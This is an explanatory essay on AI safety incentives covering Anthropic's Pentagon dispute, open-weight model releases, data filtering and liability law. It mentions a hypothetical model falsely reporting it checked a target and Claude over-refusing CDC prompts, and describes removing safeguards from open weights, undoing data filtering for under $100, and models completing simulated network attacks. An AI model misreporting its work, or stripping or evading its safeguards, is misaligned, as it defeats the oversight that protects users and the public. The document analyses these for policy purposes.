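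Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from knowing how these models behave and fail, not from second-guessing the military's expertise. Anthropic thought Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Manufacturers often set similar limits by refusing to approve a product for conditions it wasn't built for. Anthropic's limit could become unnecessary as models improve.

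The surveillance limit depends less on reliability. Anthropic did warn that Claude might accidentally collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but it was more worried about deliberate misuse, which a more accurate system would make worse. Anthropic also wrote in March that operational decisions belonged to the military and that its own limits concerned only broad areas of use. That distinction is reasonable for a rule fixed in advance, but it is hard to maintain if officers must ask the company for exceptions during an operation, as Michael alleged.

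### What the other companies agreed to

OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports OpenAI's claim that its agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. OpenAI says the contract bars using its AI for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. These stated limits are at least as restrictive as what Anthropic wanted, but The Intercept concluded that the contract's wording permits any use the government considers legal. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a message to staff and apologised for the message after it leaked.

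In May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to use their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The German broadcaster DW lists them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection. One of the seven said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies*. So even after Anthropic's exclusion, at least one company got some limit into its contract, or thought it had.

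The fullest public evidence comes from more than 400 pages of contract records that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to build prototypes for up to $200 million. They also promised to brief the Pentagon on their models, comment on its AI strategy and take part in simulated crises. Google was to hold seminars on "responsible AI". A 27 February amendment allows OpenAI to place its engineers with military commands, including in theatres of operation.

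This closeness could prevent accidents, because engineers who know a model's weaknesses can warn the people using it. The contracts also require companies to forecast the risks of their upcoming models, which could alert the Pentagon to a danger before it adopts a model. Khlaaf replies that these forecasts have so far offered little evidence, and that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on their own products. A company that predicts serious trouble with its next model gives its customer a reason not to buy it.

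One document suggests that the Pentagon wanted models that refused fewer requests. It describes the models OpenAI was to supply as having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an early draft and that it rejected the phrase. The Pentagon says the phrase is in no active contract with the company. A government lawyer initially confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation after the reporters contacted OpenAI. The corresponding passage in the 27 February contract is blacked out.

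A model that refuses fewer requests isn't always less safe. ChatGPT refuses to help members of the public choose targets for drone strikes, but an officer planning a lawful strike may need that help. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. A phrase like "minimal refusal rates" is dangerous because it covers lawful and unlawful requests alike, so a developer could satisfy it by training the model to refuse almost nothing.

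The released records are clearer about what the companies agreed to do than about what they forbade. The "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment is entirely blacked out. The Google and xAI documents have no such section, but one might appear in those companies' contracts for classified networks, which The Intercept was still waiting for.

### Two courts reach different results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a military system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary. She also held that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a chance to respond first. The Pentagon could still choose another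 supplier.

The ruling also settled whether Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during a military operation, as the government had warned it might. Undisputed evidence showed that the company couldn't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with the next version before delivering it. That concern has some basis, since a test can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions. But any supplier could tamper with a model in this way, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings are opaque.

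On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld Anthropic's exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny, this law has a broader definition, covering the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that Anthropic's motives didn't matter. It reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

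Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was targeting deceptive sabotage, not a contractor's honest enforcement of limits the government dislikes. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The majority's reading could affect safeguards at other companies, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If openly training a model to refuse can count as manipulation, the Pentagon may be able to treat a safeguard as a security risk. The Pentagon will presumably want to keep many safeguards, and the ruling doesn't require it to label any company a risk. But a supplier's lawyers now have a reason to advise it not to insist on a safeguard the Pentagon doesn't want.

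Anthropic thought Claude's unreliability justified keeping it out of two kinds of work. At the hearing in May, two judges suggested that this unreliability, together with distrust of the company, could justify excluding Claude from military systems altogether. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas said it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

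Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse thinks the full court will probably take it, because the circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but the August ruling blocks Hegseth's wider ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

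### New contract terms in June

Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June made some of the government's demands general policy. It bars companies from disabling, degrading or materially modifying a fielded AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. It also provides for ending contracts with companies that repeatedly restrict government use, and directs agencies to buy from several suppliers so that they don't depend on one.

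The ban on disabling systems prevents some accidents, but it could also keep a faulty model in use. Soldiers who depend on an AI system to track incoming drones could be killed if the supplier suddenly withdrew it. But suppose a company discovers that its model sometimes reports that it has checked a target when it hasn't. The company could withdraw the model from commercial customers the same day, but it would need the Pentagon's approval to withdraw it from a fielded system. The Pentagon knows better what would happen if the system stopped, while the company probably understands the fault better. Safety therefore depends on how quickly they share what they know, and on whether officials will accept bad news about a system they have just deployed.

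The clause changes little for Claude Gov, since Anthropic couldn't disable deployed copies anyway. It matters more for systems that a company hosts or can update remotely.

Buying from several suppliers makes it easier for the Pentagon to replace a faulty model, but also to replace a company that insists on limits. More models require more testing, and Hegseth had already cut the staff of the independent weapons-testing office.

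The memorandum's most promising change for safety is to turn its standards of reliability and control into contract terms. Nguyen and Horowitz write that agencies would test systems before deployment, monitor them in use and be able to disconnect them when something goes wrong. The Biden administration had relied on voluntary testing through a civilian standards body. A contract gives agencies more leverage because they can refuse to pay for a system that fails.

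In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees the memorandum as part of a more careful approach and notes that it bans unlawful surveillance of Americans. That ban is narrower than Anthropic's limit, which would also have covered lawful mass surveillance. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official responsible for emerging capabilities, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits. He approves of making commanders responsible for how they use AI, but questions whether people will trust this administration to carry out the policy.

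### What refusal cost Anthropic

In this dispute, a commercial developer, Anthropic, gave up revenue to keep a safety limit. Its Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, a small sum for a company with quarterly revenue in the billions. But Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures against it would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It said they would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which is at least 20 times the agreement's maximum yearly value.

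Anthropic made these estimates itself, and a company suing over its losses has a reason to estimate high. Judge Lin also suspended the measures on 26 March, so most of the predicted loss may never have happened. But more than 100 worried business customers contacted Anthropic about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration.

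Amodei refused after hearing Hegseth's threat, which makes a purely commercial explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. He may have expected a compromise, and Michael's email shows that one was still possible after the designation. Refusing may also have helped Anthropic recruit. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

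The episode is evidence of Anthropic's willingness to lose money, but not of how safe Claude is compared with the models that replaced it. A company can refuse a use because its model is less reliable than most, or because the company is more honest than most about a model of ordinary reliability.

The refusal also did little to slow the military's use of AI. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US forces had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban. By May the Pentagon had seven other suppliers for its classified networks, and Anthropic had no control over what they sold.

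## Are open-source and hobbyist developers safer or riskier?

Hobbyists have no customers or military commanders, so sales and contract terms don't affect how careful they are. Whether they are more careful than companies is a separate question from whether publishing a system makes it safer. Hobbyists can keep their programs private, and companies trained many of the most capable open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Moonshot's Kimi models.

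### What hobbyists do without

A hobbyist has no investors expecting a return, no customers waiting for a launch and usually no rival to beat. In the race models, such pressures lead developers to skip precautions. A volunteer who finds a worrying fault can stop work for six months without losing a contract, and nobody can order a release.

But hobbyists also lack most of what makes companies careful. Few have safety staff, money for testing or anyone on call when something goes wrong. They have no brand to protect, since they can abandon an embarrassing project and start another under a new username. A hobbyist couldn't afford the $20 million fix in the earlier example and, even where the law doesn't exempt open-source projects from liability, could pay only a small fraction of the loss. Their remaining reasons to be careful are conscience and the good opinion of other programmers.

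Open-source volunteers may get little recognition from other programmers for making AI safer. Bostrom (2016) notes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that volunteers write open-source software partly to demonstrate their skill, which can raise their market value. He adds that making an AI system more capable might demonstrate skill better than making it safer, or might be more fun. Norms on Hugging Face do little to counter these incentives. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on the site, which found that developers disclosed the training data for only 14% and reported anything about bias for 18%. Companies also upload models there, so these figures don't show that hobbyists are worse.

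Some non-commercial developers do serious safety work. EleutherAI began as a group of volunteers who wanted to build open language models, and later became a non-profit research institute. In 2025 it worked with the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on a large experiment in making open-weight models safer. The researchers held back their dataset of filtered material as a precaution, although both EleutherAI's culture and the project favoured publishing. Work at this scale still needs funding, and the researchers relied on processors donated by a cloud company.

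### One careless developer among many

The number of hobbyists may matter more than how careful the typical hobbyist is. If enough teams have nearly the best technology, Bostrom expects at least one of them to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

Suppose each of five companies has a 1% chance each year of carelessly releasing something dangerous. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. Now suppose 1,000 hobbyists are each ten times less likely to do so. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

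A developer can release a harmful system without being reckless. Suppose 50 people could each release the same system, and each honestly estimates whether this would do more harm than good. If only the most optimistic person favors release, the system still gets released, even if the other 49 are right. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) counted models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. It found at least 1,055 producers between January 2024 and early March 2026, 61% of whom had published just one such model. After a tool released in late 2025 automated much of the work, output rose from about 89 new models a month to about 338, and the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. If Hugging Face had persuaded 90% of them to stop, about 100 would still have remained.

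The arithmetic overstates the danger. It treats the developers' decisions as independent, but people on the same website share tools, rules and opinions. It also counts every developer as capable of serious harm, though most hobby systems are too weak for that. Hobbyists can't afford to train a frontier model, so the most harm a careless one can do depends largely on which models companies have published.

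### The case for publishing

Openness lets outsiders inspect a system, and Bostrom gives a reason to think this helps safety more than capability. Developers find out quickly if their system can't do something, but they get much less feedback about whether it is safe, so wishful thinking about safety lasts longer. Outsiders can correct it. They may also be more public-spirited than insiders, who have stronger selfish reasons to work on performance. Bostrom points out that the effect would reverse for an exceptionally altruistic group, because newcomers might dilute its focus on safety, but most groups probably believe they are exceptionally altruistic.

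Published weights also help defenders. A security team can use the same model as criminals to look for holes in its own network first. Open weights also let a hospital use a model without sending patients' records to another company. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists private hosting, open collaboration and some kinds of safety research among the benefits of open weights.

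Openness has worked well for ordinary software, where anyone can read the code, find the faulty line and send in a correction. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accept that this has helped defenders more than attackers, but doubt that highly capable AI models will follow the same pattern. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read like code, finding a flaw takes a lot of time and computing power, and there may be no simple correction. Even when there is a correction, people who have built products on the old version may never install it.

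The political argument for openness is that secret development could leave a few people in control of extremely powerful AI. OpenAI's founders made this argument in 2015, when Elon Musk said the best defence against misuse was to let as many people as possible have AI. Ben Goertzel, founder of the open-source project OpenCog, and Joel Pitt discussed the safety of open and closed development in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). They thought no method could guarantee that AGI would be friendly to people, but that developers could improve the odds. Among other things, they suggested keeping people closely involved in the early stages of a system's self-improvement and building consensus between people with very different views. Open projects have an advantage in building consensus because anyone can join the discussion.

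Goertzel and Pitt also wanted to build AGI sooner, while slow computers and immature tools would keep its progress gradual. That advice is outdated, since developers now have enormous amounts of computing power. The worry about concentrated power has held up better, because only a handful of companies can pay for that much computing.

Bostrom is less confident that many AI systems would keep each other in check. If developers all build on the same published code, their systems may share a flaw and fail together. Having several systems also wouldn't ensure that any of them stayed under human control.

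Seger and colleagues suggest other ways to get some of the benefits of open-sourcing, such as releasing a model in stages, giving researchers and auditors special access, and putting some decisions about AI under democratic oversight. These would improve outside scrutiny. But the company usually still decides who gets special access, and people who worry about corporate power object to that.

### What openness does to a race

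Publishing ideas also helps small groups catch up with large ones. In a simple model of Bostrom's, building an AI system requires several key ideas, and each researcher finds them at a steady rate. Suppose there are three ideas and a lone researcher has a 1% chance of finding each within a given period. That researcher's chance of finding all three is one in a million. A secretive laboratory of 50 such researchers has about a 40% chance of finding each idea and a 6% chance of finding all three, so it is about 60,000 times as likely to succeed. If everyone publishes and only the last idea is missing, the laboratory is only about 40 times as likely as the lone researcher to find it.

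Openness might please anyone who distrusts large companies, but it also leaves the leading developer with close rivals. If they are only weeks behind, the leader can't spend six months building and testing controls without losing its lead. Bostrom considers this an important disadvantage of openness.

In the race formula, how careful the leader can be depends on its lead divided by the enmity between rivals. Openness therefore lets the leader be more careful only if it reduces enmity by a larger factor than it reduces the lead. Openness might reduce enmity that much, because rivals who expect to share the benefits have less reason to mind losing.

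Enmity between rivals will fall only if they believe the sharing will continue. Bostrom considers a developer that publishes its early work but plans to become secretive later, when the race is most dangerous. It would gain many of the benefits of openness while giving up little, but its rivals would have no reason to expect it to keep sharing.

Bostrom tentatively concluded that developers should share methods for controlling AI and be open about their goals, but that publishing code and research had mixed effects. He was writing before today's open-weight models, and assumed that computing power and data would still give rich developers an advantage over poor ones when the algorithms were public. Publishing weights removes much of that advantage, because anyone can download the product of an expensive training run for free.

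### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

A company that finds a fault in a model it hosts can correct it for every user at once. Once it has published the weights, it can only offer a new version and hope that people switch, which criminals have good reason not to do. Seger and colleagues therefore recommend that, before releasing a model, developers assess how other people could modify it. They also conclude that some highly capable models will be too dangerous to publish, at least at first.

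Anyone who has a model's weights can remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. OpenAI did this to a version of gpt-oss before releasing the model (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The altered version refused almost nothing and was about as capable as the original.

An open-source developer also can't monitor copies of its model, whereas a company that hosts its model can look for signs of an attack and close the attacker's account. Hosted models aren't secure either. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that people still find ways around companies' filters using few resources. But the company can improve its filters afterwards.

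### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

People can remove a model's refusals, so some researchers try to keep the model from learning dangerous information. They filter documents containing it out of the initial training text.

EleutherAI and AISI tested this in the case of biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained some on all the text and others on a version without documents that mentioned certain biological topics. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. The two-stage version of the filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

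The filtered models did no better than chance on one of two tests of knowledge related to biological weapons, and they did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, which was the best result then published for a model of that kind. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, and none of the defences withstood a combination of attacks. The models were too weak to help much with a real weapon, so the tests measured knowledge and not the ability to do harm.

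Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data seems to work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford removed medical text, as a harmless stand-in, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. The filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions and lost no noticeable ability in other subjects. These results are encouraging, but frontier models may be a thousand times larger, so applying the results to them is a long extrapolation.

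Someone who already has the right data can undo the protection cheaply. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that work with proteins instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made these models worse at analysing viruses but hardly affected their work on other proteins. Restoring the lost performance cost no more than about $80 in computing power, even for the largest model. The researchers estimate that undoing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

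O'Brien and colleagues expected computing power to be cheap and thought data might be the main obstacle. The harmless research dataset they used, along with its tests, had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to build. An attacker might also need expert knowledge to build a dangerous one. Filtering is therefore a better defence against an amateur than against a well-funded laboratory.

Partial filtering may do very little. OpenAI roughly halved its use of several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model's biology scores were no lower than they would have expected without the cut. Filtering also seems better at removing knowledge than at preventing bad behaviour, which would make it a poor remedy for misalignment. O'Brien and colleagues found that it didn't reliably stop models from being toxic or complying with harmful requests, and they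 suspect that this is because such behaviour doesn't require precise knowledge.

Only a developer that trains a model from scratch can filter its initial training data. A hobbyist who adapts a published model starts with whatever that model has already learned. So data filtering, the most durable safeguard for open-weight models, is mainly available to companies and the few non-profits with enough computing power.

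### Testing for the worst case

Most developers that release open weights test how often the model refuses dangerous requests. Those tests are weak evidence of what people could do with a modified copy. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained private versions to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For these tests, Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars' worth of computing power but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. They also assumed the attacker had OpenAI's best training methods.

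The modified versions were still less capable overall than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below its "High" danger level. In biology, the modified version did slightly better than o3 on one of four main tests and worse on the other three. It was generally better than other companies' open-weight models, though often by very little. OpenAI hadn't given those models the same extra training, so its model's real lead was probably smaller. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model didn't reach the "High" level.

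OpenAI was judging its own product, but it chose a harder test than it had to, one that no hobbyist could have paid for. This is some evidence that companies take more care, although more capable models also require more care.

OpenAI also justified releasing gpt-oss by comparing it with what was already available, but that standard can miss danger that builds up over several releases. If ten developers in turn each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can say that its model added little risk, even though the tenth may be far more dangerous than the first.

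### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot faced this problem in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that was much better at hacking than its predecessor. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the release wouldn't extend what freely available models could do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's test for exploiting real software flaws.

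| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over K3. They were just enough to bring the model's score below DeepSeek's, which fits Moonshot's stated aim. But an attacker who had been using K3 could now solve more than twice as many of these tasks.

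Government tests suggest that K3 was still very capable of hacking after the cuts. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had tested K3 on a simulated attack on a company's network. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the leading US models completed 28.5 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

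AISI tested K3.1 Pro on newer and harder networks in December and found that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June with restrictions on who could use it. K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of the hacking tasks, and the testers didn't have to modify it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for Mythos 5. Each successful attack cost about $42. With so few attempts, the two models are effectively tied, and neither could break into the hardest network. None of the networks had people defending them, so the results may not apply to a well-defended company.

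The cuts may still have had some effect, because AISI tested only the released version, and the unfiltered model might have scored higher. But AISI called K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level on its tests, so the release extended what freely available models could do, despite what Moonshot's own comparison suggested.

The cuts may have been shallow because Moonshot made them late. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as K3 with much more training added. If so, Moonshot probably removed hacking material only from the added training, after K3 had already learned from unfiltered data. The models that did better in *Deep Ignorance* had never seen the filtered material.

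Moonshot gave up some performance even though it had a commercial reason to publish the strongest model it could. That is more than most hobbyists who share modified models do. But releasing the model also limited what Anthropic's caution could achieve. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos 5 kept that level of hacking ability out of general circulation for about five months. AISI had estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, which gives defenders less time to fix their systems.

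### Copies without safeguards

After a company publishes a model, hobbyists do much of the work of removing its safeguards and distributing the result. On Hugging Face, 10a Labs found 3,471 original models with safeguards removed and 8,164 compressed copies, which run more easily on home computers. Three accounts had made 52% of the copies, but removing those accounts may not be enough to stop the spread. One has since disappeared from the site along with its models, but it had made only 11% of the copies, and other accounts and websites still offer many of the same models.

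*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier study, found 11,598 models without safeguards among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or less than 2%. They averaged about 15,000 downloads each. The site had flagged only one in six as breaking its content rules. The two studies searched in different ways, so the difference between their totals doesn't measure how fast the number is growing. 10a Labs also relied heavily on keywords, which would miss a modified model with an ordinary name.

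Many people want these models for lawful reasons. A novelist may want help with a murder scene that other chatbots refuse to write, and a security researcher may need a working attack to test a defence. 10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models. It classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious, for purposes such as fraud or writing malware, and considered the other 75% ambiguous. These figures don't measure how much harm the programs have done, since most of the use is invisible.

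Hobbyists sometimes do this work for companies. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned the creator of Dolphin, a popular family of modified models, to make a version of a Mistral model that rarely refuses requests. Volunteers then made 73 more copies of it for anyone to download.

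## Who answers for the harm in each sector?

Suppose a fraudster uses one of those 73 copies to cheat a pensioner out of her savings. She could sue the fraudster, the volunteer who made the copy, Venice.ai, or Mistral, which trained the original model. But she may never find the fraudster, the volunteer probably has little money, and both companies can argue that someone else caused her loss. If the volunteer and the companies can predict this, the law gives them little reason to prevent the fraud.

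Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, encourages care only if a developer has something to lose. In the earlier example, a $20 million fix cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss from 1% to 0.5%. Under strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it was careful, the fix saves the developer an average of 0.5% of the most it could pay each year.

| Developer | Most it could pay | Yearly value of the fix in damages avoided |
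|---|---|---|
| Company with $100 billion in assets | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Company with $2 billion in assets | $2 billion | $10 million |
| Contractor with a complete legal defence | $0 | $0 |
| Armed force with immunity | $0 | $0 |
| Hobbyist with $100,000 in savings | $100,000 | $500 |

The break-even point is $4 billion. Insurance increases what victims can collect, but it encourages care only if insurers charge careful developers less.

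Most accident claims depend on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. The fix costs $20 million and prevents $50 million in expected harm, so skipping it would be negligent. In the simplest version of this rule, a company that buys the fix owes nothing, while one that skips it pays for every accident. Buying the fix then saves money even for a company with only $2 billion to lose. Negligence loses this advantage over strict liability if courts excuse accidents that the fix wouldn't have prevented. If victims can't prove that the fix existed, the company pays nothing.

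### Suing a company

It is hard for outsiders to prove that an AI model is unsafe. In a model bill for state legislatures, the Future of Life Institute (2026) points out that only the developer can see the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. It also objects that developers routinely use contracts to disclaim liability and shift it to business customers. A bank, for example, could end up paying for a fault in a model it could not inspect.

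Product liability lets victims sue over a defective design or an inadequate warning. Courts developed it for physical goods, and the institute says they have applied it inconsistently to software and AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia's product liability claims against Character.ai go ahead so far as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas in its chatbot's messages. Garcia's 14-year-old son had died by suicide after becoming attached to one of the app's chatbots. Character.ai and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

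The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide in August 2025. OpenAI replied that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly told him to seek help. A court hearing such a case has to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in a teenager's life, which is much harder than finding the cause of a mechanical failure.

### Duties on the largest developers

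California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state. Brookings describes a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so a chatbot that contributed to 60 separate suicides wouldn't qualify.

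The law's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a twentieth of what the fix costs each year, and it gives injured people no new right to compensation. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, included liability for developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that later state bills dropped that provision and focused on transparency.

The EU sets a lower threshold and much higher fines. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations. Since 2 August 2025, developers releasing such models have had to assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever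 is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. The $20 million fix would be worth buying if skipping it raised the chance of that fine by 1.4 percentage points.

The EU AI Act's duty to report incidents may be weaker than it looks. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the duty's scope depends on one uncertain definition. OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing code, and hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

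These rules don't compensate victims either. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make lawsuits easier but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the resulting gaps, including the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the many firms behind an AI product.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers must pay for injuries and some property damage caused by a defect, even if they weren't careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can sometimes presume a defect when the technology is too complex for the victim to prove one. The directive helps victims of accidents more than victims of misuse, because a model that a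 criminal uses for fraud isn't necessarily defective.

### Suing an army

Under a rule called sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a government in its own courts unless it consents. The US consented to many negligence claims in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 but kept several exceptions. One protects policy decisions that involve discretion, such as how much testing a weapon needs. Others cover combat in wartime and claims that arise abroad. A pedestrian in Texas could probably sue if a self-driving army lorry hit them because a mechanic ignored the manual, but a family that lost relatives in a mistaken drone strike overseas could not.

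US soldiers can't sue the government over most service-related injuries either, because the Supreme Court barred such suits in *Feres v. United States* (1950). Congress has since opened a claims process for medical malpractice, but not for faulty weapons.

Even successful lawsuits put little pressure on the Pentagon's budget, because a general Treasury fund pays most judgments against the government. The military might still buy the fix to protect its own people. But if $3 billion of the $10 billion loss would fall on its own troops and equipment, the fix would save it only $15 million, so it would need some other reason to spend $20 million.

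### The contractor defence

The contractor that made the equipment may also escape liability. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter pilot, survived a crash off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he couldn't get out. Boyle's father sued the manufacturer, claiming that the escape hatch was useless underwater because it opened outward against the water pressure, the Congressional Research Service (2025) recounts. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court accepted a defence against such claims. Goldberg Segalla, a law firm, quotes its three conditions:

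1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

The defence keeps juries from undermining the government's own design choices by punishing the company that carried them out. The Court added the duty to warn because a contractor might otherwise hide a fault to keep its contract.

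These conditions are hard to apply to AI. The defence covers only cases of "significant conflict" between federal policy and state law, according to LSU Law Center's *The Government Contractor Defense*. The Court gave the example of a stock helicopter that the government orders by model number. The government has no particular interest in how its hatch opens, so the manufacturer remains liable. A standard commercial AI model on GenAI.mil looks much like the stock helicopter. An AI model built to the Pentagon's own specification is closer to Boyle's case, but if the specification set only an error rate, a court would have to decide whether that was precise enough.

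The duty to warn is also limited to dangers the contractor knows about, so a company that has never studied how its model fails has nothing to disclose.

In April 2026 the Supreme Court limited military contractors' protection from lawsuits in *Hencely v. Fluor*. A suicide bomber who worked for the contractor Fluor had wounded Winston Hencely, a soldier, at a US base in Afghanistan. Hencely sued, saying Fluor had failed to supervise the man as its contract required. The Court voted six to three to let the suit continue. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) explains that combat contractors are protected only when their conduct counts as the government's own. The dissenters feared that such suits would expose military decisions to judges and make companies less willing to support combat operations. Congress could still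 restore wider protection.

After *Hencely*, a soldier injured by an AI system has a better chance of suing if the contractor skipped a test that its contract required. But if a commander ordered the company to deploy before the test was finished, the company can argue that the military made the decision. The contractor may therefore have its best defence when the military rushed it.

Defence contractors were expected to reconsider their prices and their approach to risk after the ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026). This suggests that liability influences them, but a contractor that only raises its prices passes the cost to taxpayers without improving safety.

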